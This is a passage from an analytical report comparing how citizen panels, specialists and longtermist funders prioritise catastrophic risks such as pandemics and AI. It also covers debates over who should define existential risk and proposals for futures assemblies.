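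Spending on lay panels has been small by comparison. The Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for the ranking of AI risks that the Collective Intelligence Project ran for OpenAI in 2023. The fund's 2025 list includes $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation, which promotes public participation in decisions on AI, and $79,000 for the Odyssean Institute, which advocates citizens' assemblies on catastrophic risk. The two grants make up 0.8 per cent of the round, and both are general grants that the recipients need not spend on panels.

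### The domains side by side

The table sets the panels' conclusions beside the views of specialists and the funders' choices.

| Domain | Was a rare catastrophe on the agenda? | Lay panels | Specialists | Longtermist funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National hazards | Yes, with death figures for a pandemic and a terrorist nuclear bomb | Ranked the pandemic first of ten and the bomb fifth | Their estimates put the pandemic first and the bomb second by average deaths | Large grants for biosecurity; some for preventing nuclear war |
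| Asteroids | Yes, with the odds of impact in each scenario | Wanted a space telescope, and nuclear weapons against the largest asteroids | Expect an impact that could devastate a country about once in 100,000 years | Not a main area; governments pay for most of the search |
| Solar geoengineering | In part; British briefings covered a sudden stop, but gave no odds | Mostly accepted cautious research and were wary of use | In Norwich, ranked aerosols sixth of seven options | Some research grants |
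| Gene drives | No panel chosen by lottery has considered a release | Supported modified mosquitoes on conditions | Have no agreed estimate of the ecological damage | $17.5 million to Target Malaria |
| AI | Seldom, and with no agreed odds | Wanted oversight, human control and protection from dependency | Put 18 of 24 risks at 10 per cent or more by 2030 | By far the largest area |

The panels, experts and funders broadly agree on pandemics. They differ most over AI, where panels have asked mainly for protection from everyday harms, while the funders spend mainly on preventing disaster.

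### Questions and probabilities

The main reason for the difference over AI is that organisers asked different questions. The Delphi study asked experts how likely a catastrophe was, while the Stanford participants were asked when smart glasses should record. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues put the same scenarios to experts and voters, the voters were more alarmed, contrary to the public's supposed indifference. The experts' priorities also changed with the question. Over-reliance rose 12 places when they chose concerns instead of rating harm, although more of them answered the question about concerns.

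The Swiss assembly fits this explanation less well, because its members set their own agenda and still made no specific proposal about uncontrollable AI.

Funders answer yet another question: where the next dollar would do the most good. Evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimate how useful each additional sum would be to each applicant, and Longview Philanthropy looks for problems that are large, neglected and open to quick progress. The funders' budgets therefore do not show how dangerous they think each hazard is. For example, somebody could want NASA to launch a $500 million asteroid telescope and also think that private donors should leave asteroids to NASA.

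It also matters whether panels have probabilities. Participants in the American workshops on national hazards had death figures and mostly followed them, whereas panels on geoengineering and AI mostly had no figures to accept or dispute.

Giving a panel on AI some figures would help, but organisers would have to choose them with care. Consider the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities next to the forecasts that Saeri and colleagues cite from forecasting tournaments, which concern a disaster with at least 800 million deaths:

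- Delphi study: a 21.5 per cent chance by 2030. If every such catastrophe killed exactly a million people, this would average 0.215 × 1 million = 215,000 deaths.
- Tournaments: a chance of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. With exactly 800 million deaths, this would average between 80,000 and 2.8 million deaths.

At the top of the tournaments' range, the "one in 300" risk means 13 times as many expected deaths as the "one in five" risk, but a panel told only the two probabilities would almost certainly find "one in five" more frightening. An organiser should give the size of the disaster with every probability, and say whose estimate it is.

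### Values and distrust

Longtermist funders hold values that many people on a panel may not share. Longview Philanthropy counts future people equally with people alive today, and calls itself risk-neutral. A risk-neutral donor is as willing to fund a 1 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives as a certainty of saving 100. Participants in the British dialogues on geoengineering were thinking mostly of their children when they spoke of the future.

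A donor does not need unusual values to spend heavily on AI. With 8 billion people alive, a 3 per cent chance of extinction this century comes to 240 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. If the chance were 1 in a million, the figure would be 8,000, and a donor would have to give great weight to the distant future to put AI ahead of malaria. A donor's values therefore matter more when the risk is smaller. Researchers could test values separately from estimates of risk by asking a panel to choose between two hazards with the same expected deaths, only one of which could end humanity. No panel on these technologies has been given such a choice.

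Distrust affects people's choice of remedies more than their ranking of dangers. It had little to do with the nuclear bomb's low rank, but it shaped the British demands for international control and the American preference for university research. On AI, the public is not consistently more distrustful than experts. In the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, more than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks. Voters were warier of national governments than experts were, but about 26 per cent of voters wanted technology companies to manage the risks, compared with 15 per cent of experts.

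The experts in the Delphi study assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, and rated users and the public as the most vulnerable. Holding developers responsible for preventing a disaster does not mean trusting them to do it. Saeri and colleagues argue that competition gives developers a reason to neglect safety, a view close to the public's demand for outside supervision. Funders also support some supervision. The 2025 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund include $548,000 for METR, which tests AI models, and $371,000 for AI Lab Watch.

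### How small a risk deserves a hearing

The organiser of a two-day panel has to leave out most dangers. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, offers a rule for deciding which ones: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harm AI was already doing.

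Price thinks that people who dismiss an existential risk need much stronger evidence than people who merely want others to take it seriously, because the evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An emergency department admits many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home one who has could be fatal. A criminal court does the reverse, and lets some guilty people go so that it convicts few innocent ones.

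Price bases a rough limit on the risk people should accept from AI on commercial aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one for every 10 million flights. It is unclear whether the limit would apply to each year or to each new AI model. If it applied to each model, the yearly risk would depend on how many models companies release.

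For AI, the choice of unit hardly affects the conclusion. Even the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is about 500 times the limit if the limit is annual. The unit matters more for remote dangers, where the rule is open to an objection philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a huge reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, they can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. In the same way, anyone could get any danger considered by describing a large enough disaster.

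Price accepts the point and answers that people should rely on experts to filter out idle claims, adding that the probabilities for AI are far from tiny. Cremer and Kemp object that this common answer sidesteps the problem because it gives no rule for highly speculative dangers. They suggest a minimum standard of plausibility. Some filter of this kind seems unavoidable, although whoever applies it gains a good deal of control over the agenda.

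Price's rule is about attention, which is much easier to give than money. An organiser who applied it to a panel on AI would set aside time to discuss loss of control, but the members could still decide that unemployment mattered more. Price also argues that people don't have to choose between present and future dangers, because the same regulators will have to deal with both.

### Who defines existential risk

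Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the field's founders built their own ideals into its central concept. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would therefore belong in the same category as a war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this strange.

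Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, looks more neutral. He wants humanity to make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify every threat to humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is. A future without industry would be a disaster to someone who hopes people will settle other planets, but perhaps not to someone who cares most about equality.

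Cremer and Kemp argue that these definitions also influence policy, because people who want an advanced technological future may see a halt to technology as a danger in itself. They criticise *The Precipice* for recommending research on safe AI instead of delaying AI or putting it under democratic control. They also object to Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as a defence against dangerous inventions, because a dictator could take over the system. They say that if a remedy could itself cause a catastrophe, the people who would live with it should help decide whether to accept the danger.

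Cremer and Kemp argue that relying on a single minority view of ethics is risky because philosophers disagree, though they do not claim that an unpopular theory must be false. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp would separate the scientific study of extinction from arguments about the best future, and use surveys and deliberation to find out which risks the public would take.

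The funders' procedures partly support the charge that a small circle decides. A typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve people evaluated applications in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. One was Nate Soares, whose own institute was to receive $1.6 million, nearly all of it on the recommendation of evaluators on a different track. Another, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-authored the Delphi study. The experts and funders in the comparison table are therefore not fully independent of each other, though such overlaps are normal in a small field and are not evidence of wrongdoing.

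Defenders of the field have replied that expert bodies are never a cross-section of humanity. The scientists who write the United Nations' climate reports are an example, and few people would replace them with a citizens' assembly. This is a good defence of letting specialists estimate probabilities, but it does not address who should decide how much risk to accept or which future to protect. Cremer and Kemp want to open those decisions to more people.

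A second reply is that voting would ruin philanthropy. Longview Philanthropy practises "hits-based giving", backing neglected projects in the hope that a few will be hugely successful. A committee looking for consensus would probably reject many of them. This argument is persuasive for a grant to an obscure laboratory, whose failure would harm hardly anyone. It is weaker when a project could change the risks that everybody faces, because a failure would harm people who had no say in the decision.

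*The EA community does not own its donors' money* criticises proposals to put large donors' funds under the control of a panel of effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. It argues that such proposals wrongly assume the movement has a claim on the money. A panel drawn from the general public would have no better claim. But owning the money gives a donor no special right to shape public policy, and Cremer and Kemp are at least as worried about the field's influence on the British government and the United Nations as about its grants.

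Cremer and Kemp accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid human extinction, whatever their ideals, so their criticism is strongest against the wider definitions of existential risk and against particular remedies. It gives little reason to doubt that the public would want somebody to work on preventing extinction, though it doesn't settle how much people would spend on it.

A funder could test whether a citizens' assembly would choose similar projects to its own by giving the assembly $1 million to allocate, a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Both the funder's staff and their critics would give evidence. If the assembly chose much the same projects, the funder could answer the charge of elitism. If it did not, members' reasons would show whether they disagreed with the funder about the probabilities, the values or the remedies.

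In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose "futures assemblies", citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery with an explicit mandate to represent the interests of future generations. Because members would not face re-election, they would not share elected politicians' strong incentive to favour results that arrive before the next election. They would also hear evidence about the long term that a busy legislature tends to neglect.

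A futures assembly's mandate settles in advance much of what Cremer and Kemp want the public to decide. Members would work out how to serve people not yet born, but could not conclude that those people should count for less than the living. That may be a fair way to correct a political system in which future people have no vote, but future people also cannot tell the assembly if it misjudges what they want. One solution would be to hold two assemblies. The first, with no mandate to favour anyone, would decide how much weight the future should get, and the second would apply that decision to particular risks.
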